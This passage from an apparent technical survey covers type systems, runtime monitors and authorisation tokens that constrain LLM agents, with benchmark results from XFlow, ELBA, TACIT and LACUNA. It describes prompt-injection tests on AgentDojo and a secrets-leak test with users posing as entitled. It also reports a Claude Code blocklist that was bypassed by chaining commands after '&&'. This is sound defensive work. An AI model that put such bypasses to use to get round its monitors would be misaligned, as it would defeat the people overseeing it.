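The source policy limits who may propose a value, and the commit policy sets what must happen before later stages can rely on it. When the reviewer's agent writes a verdict, XFlow records it as proposed, checks its type, and then waits for a person to approve it. Before the run, a compiler checks that every stage and value exists and that no stage lets a participant write a value in violation of that value's source policy.

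This is closer to a check on roles than anything in Concordat, because the declaration specifies who may produce the verdict. The designer fixes that permission before the run, though. XFlow's `handoff` command changes who continues the work, but it doesn't grant a permission as an authorisation message does.

Li and colleagues tested XFlow on a later version of the benchmark, τ³-bench. They extracted rules from each policy document and counted a run as compliant if it broke none of them:

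| Model and domain | Compliant, without → with XFlow | Passed, without → with XFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, retail | 96.5% → 100.0% | 65.5% → 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, airline | 91.8% → 100.0% | 61.2% → 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, telecom | 77.2% → 82.5% | 56.1% → 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, retail | 95.6% → 99.1% | 87.6% → 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, airline | 87.8% → 93.9% | 81.6% → 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, telecom | 63.7% → 100.0% | 99.1% → 100.0% |

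Compliance rose in every row, with little reduction in completed tasks. It did not always reach 100%, perhaps because XFlow may nudge the model towards a required step instead of blocking the tool. A policy document can also contain rules that the designer never turned into a gate.

One of their airline runs shows how hard it is to recognise consent. A customer wanted to correct the name on a booking. The ordinary agent asked whether the date of birth was still right, the customer said yes and asked for the name change, and the agent changed the name. Li and colleagues count this as a violation because the customer had confirmed the date of birth but not the name change. With XFlow, the agent asked again before changing anything. Concordat's keyword test would have accepted the customer's first yes as consent.

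### What is static and what can stall

These systems check the form of the protocol before the run. Concordat verifies that every state has a way to finish, XFlow verifies that every stage and value exists, and Bocchi and colleagues verify that each monitor can evaluate its conditions. The model's actions are not known in advance, so the software blocks illegal ones individually as the model attempts them.

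Blocking prevents the forbidden act but may leave the task unfinished. Concordat guarantees that a route to `sent` exists, but that route depends on the professor, who may be on holiday. Even after the professor approves the verdict, the agent may run out of budget before sending it. A late verdict is usually less harmful than an unauthorised one, but the journal still needs someone to notice the delay and step in.

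Checking each agent's protocol separately does not show that the protocols are compatible. Two agents could still be left waiting for each other, even though each protocol has a path to a final state. Projecting the protocols from a single global type would prevent this mismatch, and Sikaroudi lists such projection as future work. XFlow avoids the mismatch by running the whole workflow in one system, which the journal and the professor would both have to trust.

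The parts for a combined system already exist. Bocchi and colleagues' implementation turns projected local types into finite-state machines, and Concordat enforces protocols in that form. A journal could therefore write one global type and derive each agent's protocol from it. The protocols would then be compatible, but progress would still not be guaranteed, because a model can always stop calling tools.

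## Type-checking the programs that agents write

Concordat enforces its protocols at runtime because, as Sikaroudi points out, nobody can check a language model in advance. But a type checker can check programs that the model writes. If the model can act only by submitting programs, and each must pass the type checker before it runs, then the first condition holds for the programs even though the model remains unchecked.

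### A program with an expected type

Zhou and colleagues call this approach language-based agent control. ELBA, the system behind their AI calculator, adds one function to Haskell:

```haskell
agent :: Defs -> Prompt -> t
```

`Defs` lists the functions and types that the model may use, `Prompt` is text, and `t` is the type the surrounding program needs at that point. When execution reaches this call, ELBA sends all three to the model and runs the returned program only if it has type `t`.

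The calculator's type allowed no effects, but most agents need some. Zhou and colleagues take the example of an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries that come from DBLP, a database of computer-science publications. In simplified form, its library looks like this:

```haskell
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
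```

The programmer asks for a program of type `BibIO ()`, where `()` means that it returns no value. `BibIO` is an effect type, and a program with this type can only compute and call the three library functions. Haskell's ordinary `writeFile` has the effect type `IO`, so a program that calls it fails the check.

The `Trusted` type prevents the model from inventing entries. The library hides the type's constructor, the function that builds its values, so the model's program can get a `Trusted Bib` only from `dblpFetchBib`. The program can still sort the entries by year or pick out the earliest, which would be awkward with a single tool that fetched an entry and wrote it to the file in one step.

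In a test on 100 topics with Claude Sonnet 5, an ordinary agent with a web-search tool got the authors, year or DOI wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations. The ELBA agent made no such errors in 925. The types may not explain the whole difference, since the ordinary agent wrote its entries from search results and memory. The types don't check relevance, so a genuine DBLP entry on the wrong topic would pass.

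A journal could protect the professor's approval in the same way:

```haskell
askProfessor :: Verdict -> ReviewIO (Maybe (Approved Verdict))
sendVerdict  :: Approved Verdict -> ReviewIO ()
```

`Maybe` allows for a refusal. A model that wrote a ZipperGen workflow could leave out the approval and still pass the type check. Here, a program without `askProfessor` would fail the check because it would have nothing to give to `sendVerdict`. The type also ties the approval to a particular verdict, so the model can't get one text approved and send another.

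### What a sub-agent inherits

The model writes each program in one go, before it has seen any results. If it needs to look at a result before deciding what to do next, its program can call `agent` again:

```haskell
do hits <- dblpSearch "differential privacy"
   bib  <- dblpFetchBib (head hits)
   agent bibLib ("Continue. First result: " ++ show bib)
```

The inner call is the last step of a program of type `BibIO ()`, so Haskell infers that the sub-agent's program must have this type too. The sub-agent therefore cannot use `writeFile`, even if nobody told it about the rule. Instructions alone are less reliable, because an agent may forget to pass them on.

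An agent can give its sub-agent less authority than it has itself, but not more. If it asks for a `String`, for example, the sub-agent can only compute a value. If the agent's own program has type `BibIO`, a call of type `IO ()` inside it doesn't type-check.

ELBA's file library allows finer limits. A value of type `Path` is a capability for one directory and everything below it, and the operator `//` narrows it. An agent with access to `root` could ask for a function and then apply it to a smaller part of the directory:

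```haskell
(agent fileLib "Summarise the notes" :: Path -> RIO String)
    (root // "notes")
```

`RIO` is the effect type for file access. The sub-agent's program receives a capability only for the notes. Narrowing access this way is optional, so the model that writes the outer program may omit it.

### The theorem behind ELBA

Zhou and colleagues state their guarantee for any typed language L, and write L_agent for the same language with agent calls added. A trace is the sequence of tool calls with observable side effects that a program makes in one run. A type-system property is a statement about traces that holds for every program of a given type. For example, a property of `BibIO ()` could be that every entry written to the file came from DBLP.

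```
Property.   P is a property of type t in L if, for every program e,
            e : t  implies  P(traces(e)).

Theorem.    Every type-system property of L
            is also a type-system property of L_agent.
```

The proof treats the model as an arbitrary function that returns programs. It replaces each agent call with an ordinary function in L that queries the model, type-checks the reply and evaluates it. The result is a program in L with the same type and traces, so the original property covers it. Generated programs may contain further agent calls, so the proof uses induction on nesting depth and requires a limit on that depth.

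The theorem carries over to L_agent only what L already enforces, which includes nothing about protocol roles unless somebody encodes them in types. It also assumes that the code around the agent is written in L, and that L has a function that can type-check and evaluate a program at run time. If a library exposes the constructor of `Trusted` by mistake, the property fails in L and therefore in L_agent.

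The traces contain tool calls but not requests to the model, so a program of type `Int` may look free of effects even though its agent call sends the prompt to the model. If the prompt contains a confidential paper and the model runs on a company's servers, that company receives the paper.

### Assuming that the attack works

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on the Slack suite of AgentDojo, in which an agent handles messages and web pages for a workplace. The suite pairs 21 user tasks with five attacks, for 105 combinations. All four models they tested resisted the attack in every combination, even without a policy, so results on the standard attacks could not show whether the policy made any difference.

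They therefore assumed that the prompt injection succeeds. Whenever a sub-agent received data containing an attack, they deleted its real task and left the attacker's text as its only instruction. They ran the 105 combinations seven times with each model, for a total of 735 runs:

| Model | Attacks resisted, without → with policy | Tasks completed, without → with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 → 735 | 523 → 351 |
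| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 → 735 | 557 → 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 → 735 | 558 → 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 → 735 | 494 → 294 |

AgentDojo's scoring counted 29 of the runs with the policy as successful attacks because the agent had opened a certain web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed these runs by hand and found no security violation.

The policy reduced the share of completed tasks by 23 to 33 percentage points. The loss was similar without attacks, so they were not the main reason. With no attacker, the four models together completed 64 of 84 tasks without the policy and 37 with it.

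Under the policy, an agent that reads untrusted data drops to the trust level assigned to the data's source. This stops an attacker's text from triggering a privileged action, but it also stops agents that have good reason to act on what they read. A reviewer's agent, for example, reads a stranger's paper and then sends the editor a verdict based on it. A journal that used this policy without exceptions would prevent its reviewers' agents from reporting.

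ELBA allows exceptions. A sub-agent can write a message in isolation and return it in a sealed wrapper that records where its contents came from. The outer agent keeps its own level of trust because it passes the wrapper on unopened. The sending tool then checks whether the recipient may receive a message with those origins. The journal could let verdicts influenced by the author reach only the editor.

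With other strict defences, agents also complete fewer tasks or take longer. CaMeL, in which the model writes its whole program before it reads any untrusted data, completed 61 of the 84 tasks without policies and 20 with them. ELBA lost fewer tasks, but it took about three times as long as CaMeL because it calls the model again as data arrives. Zhou and colleagues suggest using such a policy as a filter: the system automatically allows whatever the policy permits and asks a person about the rest. That seems practical for one verdict per paper, but less so for an agent that sends hundreds of messages a day.

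### Capabilities in Scala types

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, which applies the same idea to Scala 3. Scala's types can track individual resources. A function that takes a string and writes it to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where the braces list the capabilities the function holds. A function of type `String -> Unit` holds none, so it can only compute.

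TACIT uses this to keep secrets from the agent's own model. It puts confidential data in a wrapper:

```scala
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The model's program can transform the contents with `map`, but only by means of a function without capabilities, and the result stays in the wrapper:

```scala
paper.map(text => text.length)                       // accepted
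paper.map(text => { f.write(text); text.length })    // rejected
```

If the program prints a classified value, the user sees the contents but the model receives `Classified(****)`. The program can also send the value to a second model that the user trusts, such as one on the user's own computer, and get back a classified answer. The professor's agent could therefore use a cloud model to organise a review without sending it the paper.

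Ordinary Scala includes casts and reflection, which code could use to remove a capability from its type. TACIT compiles the agent's code in safe mode, a restricted form of the language without these features. A library author can still use them in a module marked `@assumeSafe`, which the compiler accepts without enforcing those restrictions.

The threat model treats the cloud model, the code it writes and everything it reads as possibly malicious. It assumes that the compiler, the capability library, the software that runs the checked code, and the second model can be trusted. It doesn't cover wrong answers or leaks through timing. If the program starts an external command, the types don't restrict what that command does. Computer-checked proofs exist for the underlying type system, but not yet for the full guarantee of safe mode.

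Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a directory of secrets. They paired 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injections and added 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them. This made 131 trials for each model:

| Model | Trials without a leak, plain → classified | Ordinary tasks completed, plain → classified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 129 → 131 | 83.3% → 99.2% |
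| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 → 131 | 88.3% → 90.0% |

Ten of the 13 leaks came from users' requests rather than injections. The increase in completed tasks may be an artefact, because Sonnet often ran out of turns or time in the plain version and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

These models performed about as well when writing Scala as when making ordinary tool calls. On τ²-bench, success rates rose by between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points for three models in two domains. On SWE-bench Lite, a test of fixing bugs in real software, MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

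The drawbacks of the restrictions are clearer in the stock AgentDojo suites. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks, compared with 81.4% and 68.6% in CaMeL's published results. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%. Across 1,926 trials, one attack counted as successful. The agent booked the right hotel, but its reply to the user quoted reviews in which the attacker had recommended another one.

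An agent can give a sub-agent some of its own capabilities, and the compiler will reject any sub-agent program that needs more. Odersky and colleagues left tests with several agents to future work. In *LACUNA*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built agent calls into Scala itself. By default, the sub-agent can use every variable visible at the point of the call, including capabilities. To share less, a programmer can put the call in a separate function, which limits the sub-agent to the function's arguments and the program's global definitions.

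### What the compiler proves and what the library checks

Both ELBA and TACIT combine types with checks during the run:

| Resource | The compiler ensures before the run | The library checks during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Files in ELBA | Every file operation uses a `Path` | The path, after following links, stays inside the permitted directory |
| Information flow in ELBA | Every effect goes through the library | The data's origins permit this action |
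| Files in TACIT | A file capability cannot outlive the block of code that receives it | The path lies inside the permitted directory |
| Secrets in TACIT | Only functions without capabilities can process the contents | The file lies in a classified directory |
| Commands and network in TACIT | The program holds the capability it needs | The command or host is on the permitted list |

The perfect scores on the Slack suite came from checks made while the programs ran. ELBA used an existing Haskell library called LIO, which keeps a label recording the origins of everything the program has read. When the program tries to send something, LIO compares the label with what the destination accepts and raises an error if they don't match. LIO is therefore a monitor, and the type checker guarantees that every act of the program passes through it. This meets much of the third condition for programs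 that the model writes.

Without types, a monitor may have to work out what a command does from its text. Zhou and colleagues cite a fault that a Claude Code user reported in March 2026. The tool checked only the first part of a chained shell command against its list of forbidden commands, so it did not block forbidden commands that came after `&&`.

Like any runtime check, LIO may stop a program only after it has taken steps that can't be undone. ELBA asks the model for a new program after a type error, which is found before any of the program has run, but not after a runtime error.

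### A static check in the middle of a task

In these systems, agents write the programs after the task begins. The check is still static because the compiler examines each whole program before any of it runs, and the result covers every input and branch.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an account that holds 100. They ask for code that subtracts 50 and returns the new balance as a number. The model's code subtracts 50 but returns text. The compiler rejects the whole program, so the balance stays at 100. A language that checks types only as the code runs would subtract the 50 before catching the error. A monitor that checks one action at a time has the same weakness.

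However, a task can still fail after some of its programs have run. If the agent's first program reads the paper and its second never passes the check, the agent has seen the paper but the editor gets no verdict. This was rare in ELBA's AgentDojo runs, where only 7 of 2,688 exceeded the retry limit.

Weaker models have more trouble. In LACUNA's tests on τ²-bench, the compiler rejected 89% of the programs that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote for the telecom domain. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of all 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That 14-percentage-point drop is considerable, although Zhao and colleagues describe the two results as on par. Models that write better Scala should have a smaller drop.

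### From effects to a conversation

None of these types specifies the sequence of messages in a conversation. A program of type `BibIO ()` may search, fetch and append in any order and any number of times. Its effect type is the same at every line, whereas a reviewer's local type changes with every message.

*ETAS* (2026) presents an agent language whose specifications also restrict the order of operations. Such a specification could describe one reviewer's part, but the journal would still need to ensure that the editor's program expects the same order. Projection from a global type provides that guarantee.

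Effect types and session types are closely related. *Using session types as an effect system* (2016) translates a small language with effect types for memory into processes with session types. In the other direction, programmers can embed session types in a language such as Haskell. King, Ng and Yoshida (2019), in *Multiparty Session Type-safe Web Development with Static Linearity*, did this in PureScript, a similar language for web applications. Their tool projects a global protocol to a finite-state machine for each role and turns every state into a type. In simplified notation, the journal's reviewer would get these functions:

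```haskell
receivePaper :: Reviewer Start Reading File
sendAccept   :: Report -> Reviewer Reading Done ()
sendReject   :: Report -> Reviewer Reading Done ()
```

Each type gives the state before the step, the state after it, and the result. Two steps can be chained only if the first ends in the state where the second begins. A program of type `Reviewer Start Done ()` therefore cannot send a verdict before it receives the paper or send two verdicts. The library hides the channel, so the program can't keep a copy of it.

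ELBA accepts any expected type, and Zhou and colleagues mention a Haskell session-type library among those it could reuse. A programmer could therefore ask for this, although nobody has yet reported trying it:

```haskell
agent journalLib "Review the paper" :: Reviewer Start Done ()
```

If the resulting program received the paper and then called a sub-agent, Haskell would infer the type `Reviewer Reading Done ()` for the sub-agent. This type describes exactly the rest of the reviewer's part, which Concordat cannot yet hand over.

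Types of this form are not enough for an agent that takes part in several conversations. They handle only one channel, so they cannot express session delegation, as *Multiparty Session Programming with Global Protocol Combinators* (2020) points out. Some Haskell libraries instead keep a table of channels in the type, according to *Session Type Inference in Haskell* (2011). Another option is linear types, which require a program to use a value exactly once. Either approach would probably make it harder for a model to write programs that type-check.

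The other participants need checking too. ELBA's theorem covers one application in one language, and the editor's server belongs to the journal, so the server would need its own type check against the same global type, or a monitor. In Scala, *Speak Now* (2026) generates a typed interface for each role from a global protocol. TACIT could build on this if the agent's code can use the generated interface in safe mode.

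If one organisation runs all the participants, the model could write the whole conversation as a single program. *HasChor* (2023) presents a Haskell library that derives each participant's program from such a program. *Efficient, Portable, Census-Polymorphic Choreographic Programming* (2024) describes a related library, MultiChor, which lists the participants in the program's type. If the expected type included that list, the compiler would reject a program that brought in an unlisted sub-agent.

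The types would not guarantee that a verdict ever arrives. In Haskell, a program that loops forever can have any type, including `Reviewer Start Done ()`. The editor would also be left waiting if ELBA failed halfway through because the model ran out of retries.

These types also don't record permission, but a hidden constructor could add it. The student's part in the protocol of Ghilezan and colleagues could then look like this:

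```haskell
receiveAuth   :: Student Start Authorised (Permit Reviewer)
receiveExtend :: Permit Reviewer -> Student Authorised Writing ()
sendReport    :: Report -> Student Writing Done ()
```

Only `receiveAuth` produces a permit. In a single program, the order of the states already ensures that the permission arrives first. The permit matters when the student's agent hands the rest of the conversation to a sub-agent after `receiveAuth`. The sub-agent's expected type would let it continue from `Authorised`, but it couldn't receive the extension unless the first agent also passed it the permit. Delegating the session and passing the authorisation would remain separate acts, as in the 2014 theory.

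Haskell has a value called `undefined` that belongs to every type, so a program could supply it in place of a permit. `receiveExtend` would therefore have to inspect the permit before doing anything else, so that a program that supplied `undefined` would crash. The permit's type should also identify the conversation, so that permission to review one paper doesn't work for another. And since the library would create a permit whenever an authorisation message arrived, it would have to check that the sender was entitled to send it.

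## Permissions that are decided while the agents run

In the typed protocols so far, one participant gives another a permission by sending a message. On the web, an agent more often gets permission from a separate server, as a token that it attaches to its requests. The token can expire, or someone can cancel it, without any message in the agents' conversation. This is a problem for the second condition, which requires every change of authority to be a message in the typed protocol.

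### Tokens and scopes

OAuth is the usual way to let a program act for a person without giving it that person's password. Suppose the professor wants an agent to review papers. The agent sends the professor's browser to the journal's authorisation server, which shows a request for two named permissions, called scopes, `paper:read` and `verdict:send`. If the professor agrees, the server issues an access token, and the agent attaches it to every request to the submission server. Anyone who holds a copy of an ordinary token can use it.

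A designer could include the authorisation server in the global type:

```
agent     → auth      : request(scopes)
auth      → professor : ask(scopes)
professor → auth      : agree()
auth      → agent     : grant(reviewer)
```

A checker could then treat `grant` like the `auth1` message in the journal's protocol. However, current agent protocols keep this exchange separate from the work, or do not specify what the grant means.

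*Authorization* (2026) sets out the July 2026 authorisation rules for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Support for authorisation is optional, but a server that supports it must check that each token is meant for it, and must not accept or forward any other token. If a token lacks a scope that the operation needs, the server should refuse the request and list the required scopes. The agent can then ask the authorisation server for a token with broader scope and try again.

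The tool's server may work out the required scopes from the request, so a designer may not be able to list them in advance. When the agent requests authorisation again, it adds the new scopes to the earlier ones. Its authority therefore tends to grow during a long task, even if each sub-agent receives less than the agent that called it. Tools that run on the agent's machine and communicate through standard input and output usually take their credentials from the environment, without a grant message.

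Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for handing tasks to other agents. Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, an agent can pause a task to ask for authorisation. The agent that assigned the task can then pause its own task and pass the request up the delegation chain to a person. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project on agent identity, points out that A2A doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone can revoke it.

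A2A also recommends sending the credential outside the A2A conversation, because any agent that relayed it within the conversation could read it. A checker that received only the A2A messages would therefore detect the pause but not the granting of permission.

An A2A request also has no field for the operation. The receiving agent has to infer it from free text such as "Restart payments-api in production", so a checker has nothing to compare with a permission. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller names the operation. The name could only narrow the caller's existing permissions, because otherwise a caller could gain authority just by claiming it. No such extension is registered yet.

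South and colleagues propose a fuller token that identifies the agent, the person who delegated to it, the permissions and the contexts in which they apply. It carries signatures that a service can verify. The professor could issue one token for journal work and another for personal errands, and the journal would reject the second. Such a token would also help with the rival who copies the professor's program. The type checker accepts `professor+` as written, but the journal could require proof that the program acts for the professor before letting it join.

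### One token through three hops

Suppose the professor's agent hands the reading to a sub-agent at another company. The sub-agent requests the paper from the submission server, which fetches the file from a storage service. Each receiver needs a token intended for it.

Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describes how a program can trade the token it received for one that the next service will accept. The program sends the old token to the authorisation server and names the next service. By the last hop, the token might contain this:

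```json
{ "sub": "professor",
  "aud": "storage",
  "scope": "paper:read",
  "exp": "12:05",
  "act": { "sub": "submission-server",
           "act": { "sub": "sub-agent",
                    "act": { "sub": "agent" } } } }
```

Here `sub` is the person whose authority the token carries, `aud` is the service that may accept it, and `exp` is the expiry time, which a real token gives as a number. The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and nested ones identify earlier actors.

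| Hop | The receiver can check | The receiver cannot tell from the token |
|---|---|---|
| Agent → sub-agent | The token is genuine, current and meant for the sub-agent's service | Whether the editor agreed to a sub-agent |
| Sub-agent → submission server | The professor is the subject, the sub-agent is the current actor, and the scope covers reading | Whether reading is the right step at this point in the review |
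| Submission server → storage | The submission server is the current actor, and the scope covers reading | Whether the professor has since cancelled the first token |

The authorisation server makes its own check at each exchange. A token can include a `may_act` claim, which identifies who may become the next actor. If the first token names the sub-agent in this claim, the server can refuse an exchange by anyone else. It can also drop `verdict:send` from the new token, since the sub-agent only needs to read. Jones allows this narrowing but doesn't require it, so whether it happens depends on the server's policy.

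Under the standard, services must decide on access using only the token's main claims and the current actor. The earlier actors in the nested history are there for information only, so the storage service can't use that list to enforce a rule such as "no paper that passed through an outside agent".

*SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, defines conditions under which services could rely on the nested list. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), also still a draft, proposes rules for preserving and validating the path.

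AGNTCY gives a sample token that is closer to what the type theory needs. It contains a task identifier, a permitted action, the resource and a key that the holder must prove it has. The task and the action serve much the same purpose as the channel and the role in the system of Ghilezan and colleagues. AGNTCY's identity service doesn't issue such tokens yet.

### When a permission arrives, and who receives it

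A permission "decided at run time" can mean five different things, which the type theory handles very differently. Only the timing of the permission may be open, or only its recipient. Someone may choose among several permissions during the run, or an outside event may end a permission. The role or tool may also not have existed when the designer wrote the protocol.

It fully covers the timing of a known permission, as with `auth1` in the journal's protocol. An A2A pause could work in the same way if the designer typed the grant as a message:

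```
a[agent+]?grant(reviewer).  a[reviewer-]!final(). 0
```

The recipient can vary too, as when several students' programs wait on the shared channel `assist`. But the types don't establish which students are eligible. If the editor excludes anyone who has written a paper with the author, the professor's program needs a way to check whether a student has done so before it sends the channel.

### Which permission someone grants

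The professor might let the agent take notes, let it act as reviewer, or refuse altogether. The 2014 language has no choice between messages, but an extension could type the decision like this:

```
professor → agent : { assist(reader).    agent → editor : notes().   end,
                      appoint(reviewer). agent → editor : final().   end,
                      refuse().          agent → editor : decline(). end }
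```

The checker would examine each branch with only the permission granted there, so it would reject an agent's program that sent `final` after `assist`. The check wouldn't depend on how the professor decides, so the choice could come from a database entry, a button or a language model's judgement. If a person must decide, a human-only step like Concordat's could enforce that during the run.

This works because the designer lists every possible grant, as Pantović and colleagues did with the exams that Alice's university might choose. If a tool server creates a new scope for each request, the designer can't list the grants in advance. However, one type can cover many choices that seem endless. The journal may receive any number of papers, but if each gets its own channel, permission to review one paper doesn't apply to another.

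Limits on values, such as "may spend up to £200", require a richer type system in which types can refer to the amount, as in the authorisation languages of Fournet, Gordon and Maffeis and of Swamy, Chen and Chugh. Such a limit isn't a role, and defining a separate role for every amount would be impractical.

A model could also translate the professor's ordinary English into a permission. South and colleagues outline a way to turn such instructions into access-control rules that people can audit. If the model's output must be `assist`, `appoint` or `refuse`, a checker can check everything that follows from that output, but it cannot establish that the model interpreted the professor's instructions correctly.

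### Expiry and revocation

The 2014 theorem relies on permissions lasting. Once a program has received a role, no other participant can take it away. In the later systems a program can lose a permission, but only by giving it away itself. None of these theorems covers the case where an editor discovers a conflict of interest and wants to remove the reviewer at once.

The protocol could include a withdrawal message, after which the reviewer's program has nothing left to do as reviewer. With choice added to the theory, a checker could verify that the program stops when it receives this message. It still couldn't prevent the following sequence:

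```
12:00:00    editor sends withdraw()
12:00:01    reviewer sends final()
12:00:02    withdraw() reaches the reviewer
```

At 12:00:01, everything the reviewer's program has received indicates that it may send the verdict. No check on that program could catch the problem, because the revocation hasn't reached it yet, so the editor's program has to reject the late verdict. Types can therefore cover an orderly withdrawal but can't make revocation take effect everywhere at once.

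Expiry at a fixed time is easier to handle because every participant can know the deadline beforehand. *Timed Multiparty Session Types* (Bocchi, Yang and Yoshida, 2014) adds clocks and time limits to protocols. Applying this approach to permissions would require a new proof, and the participants' clocks would have to agree closely enough to enforce the deadline.

Revoking a token also doesn't necessarily revoke the one exchanged for it. Jones states that an exchange creates no tight link between the two. If the professor revokes the first token at 12:02, the sub-agent's token may still open the paper until 12:05. A deployment can pass the revocation on, but the standard doesn't require this.

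Short token lifetimes reduce the damage. One example in the standard uses a one-minute token. But the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, points out that agents may keep working long after the person who started them has left. They then need refresh tokens, which obtain new access tokens without asking the person again. The server can refuse each renewal, but only if somebody has told it that the permission was withdrawn.

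### A role or tool that nobody foresaw

Suppose the journal decides during a review that it needs a statistical referee, a role that the protocol doesn't include. In the 2014 theory, a program can receive permission to act in a role only if its code names that role, so a program that names only `reviewer` can't receive `statistician`.

A more flexible calculus might let a broker pass on unknown roles without using them. But to act as statistician, a program needs instructions for that role's messages. Those instructions did not exist when the checker approved the system, so the original check cannot cover the new role.

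The journal can still write a new protocol and check it before the referee starts. ZipperGen does something similar with workflows that a model writes during a run. The check gives a guarantee for the new part, and the designer has to specify how that part connects with the old one. An agent that finds an unfamiliar tool on the web and calls it immediately has skipped the check.

### Permission as a path through a graph

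Ibrahim and Li object to static scopes for several reasons. A token's contents stay the same when circumstances change, and an agent may produce an action that nobody listed when issuing the token. A chain of agents needs several nested tokens. A scope limits what an application may do for the professor but doesn't define what the professor may do, so the service has to decide that separately.

The step-up procedure in the Model Context Protocol lets an agent get a new token when it meets an unexpected request, which solves part of this problem. It helps much less when an agent's authority has to be reduced. The typed calculi have the same weakness, since they treat a permission as fixed once an agent receives it.

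Ibrahim and Li instead keep delegations in a graph that a server consults at every request. For the journal, the entries might be:

```
professor          delegatee   agent          (expires 17:00)
agent              delegatee   sub-agent
session7           actor       sub-agent
journal/paper117   holder      session7
folder117          in_scope    journal/paper117
folder117          viewer      professor
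```

An agent may view the folder if it has both a chain of valid delegations from a person who may view the folder and an active session in the folder's scope or a scope that contains it. Here the sub-agent meets both conditions until 17:00. If the professor removes the first entry, or the journal closes the session, the next request fails.

Conditions on a delegation can restrict when or where it applies. The design also allows for a limit on the number of hops, which the professor could set to zero to forbid sub-agents. A delegation can also require approval by several people, but a trusted component outside the graph's basic rules has to count the approvals.

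Their soundness theorem is about every permission r that the graph extends to agents:

```
If the server allows agent a to use permission r on object o,
then some person u exists such that
    u has permission r on o,
    a chain of valid delegations leads from u to a, and
    a has an active session in a scope that covers o.
```

The proof relies on agents and people having separate types in the graph, so the original rules for people can't grant an agent access. The only rule that can do so requires both a suitable delegation chain and a suitable session. Induction over the folder hierarchy shows that every such chain starts with a person who has the permission. Revocation therefore takes effect at the next check. If a removed entry or an expired condition leaves no person who satisfies all three lines, the server denies the request.

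The theorem gives a weaker guarantee about attenuation. Its second line requires a chain of delegations but doesn't require anyone in the chain to have delegated permission r. If the professor can both view and edit a folder, a plain delegation made for viewing also satisfies the theorem for editing. To exclude editing, the designer has to add a condition or use a more detailed model. Ibrahim and Li say that a general ordering of broader and narrower permissions depends on the domain.

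The performance tests used synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack and ran on a laptop-class processor. In the largest Drive test, the graph grew from 766,600 entries to 786,300. Across all 13 tests, the median check took up to 32% longer than without the agent rules but stayed under 7 milliseconds. The mean rose by up to 120%, so some checks were much slower than the median. Median write times were between 4.5 and 9.4 milliseconds.

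These delays are small next to the seconds a language model may take to answer. The comparison between the original and extended systems isn't entirely like for like, since the original handled only checks, while a fifth of the extended system's operations were writes. The delegation chains were also short, with at most two hops beyond the first agent.

### Limits that cryptography enforces

The graph requires a server that answers every request correctly. *MAGIQ* (Avizeh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) puts some limits into the messages themselves. An agent's owner decides which other agents it may contact, how many sessions it may hold, how many messages it may send in each, and how long it may stay active.

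The message limit uses a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. For a budget of three messages, the agent starts with a secret value s0 and computes:

```
s1 = H(s0)      s2 = H(s1)      s3 = H(s2)
```

The owner signs s3. The agent reveals s2 with its first message, and the receiver checks that H(s2) equals s3. The agent then reveals s1 with its second message and s0 with its third. It can't send a valid fourth message, because that would require a value whose hash is s0. A separate signed token enforces the list of permitted contacts.

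Avizeh and colleagues prove that the system enforces its limits even if an attacker controls the network and has a quantum computer. The proof also covers agents that are corrupt before they start communicating, even if they share their keys. It assumes honest users and an honest certificate authority, and the time limits depend on a trusted clock.

This achieves something like the permission counting of Pantović and colleagues without a type checker. A language model can use its allotted messages as it likes but cannot exceed the limit. However, the count does not depend on what the messages contain, so an agent allowed three messages could use the first to send a verdict that the professor had not approved. The owner also sets the limits before the session begins, so on their own they don't help when somebody withdraws a permission halfway through.

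### Whether a right can ever leak

A server can check whether the rival has access now. The editor may prefer to know beforehand whether any sequence of permitted grants could ever give the rival access. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976).

They describe permissions as a table with a row for each subject, such as a person or program, and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights over that object. Commands change the table if certain rights are present:

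```
command delegate(professor, student, paper)
    if    review is in cell (professor, paper)
    then  enter review into cell (student, paper)
```

Commands may also delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. A right leaks if some command can add it to a cell that didn't have it. This definition counts even grants that everyone wants as leaks, so an analyst would first exclude the subjects they trust from the analysis.

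Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of commands and every initial table, whether a given right can leak. Their proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and rights record the symbol in that square, the position of the machine's head and which square comes next. Commands carry out the machine's steps and create a subject when the head reaches a new square. One more command enters a special right only when the machine halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether this right leaks could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Turing had proved impossible.

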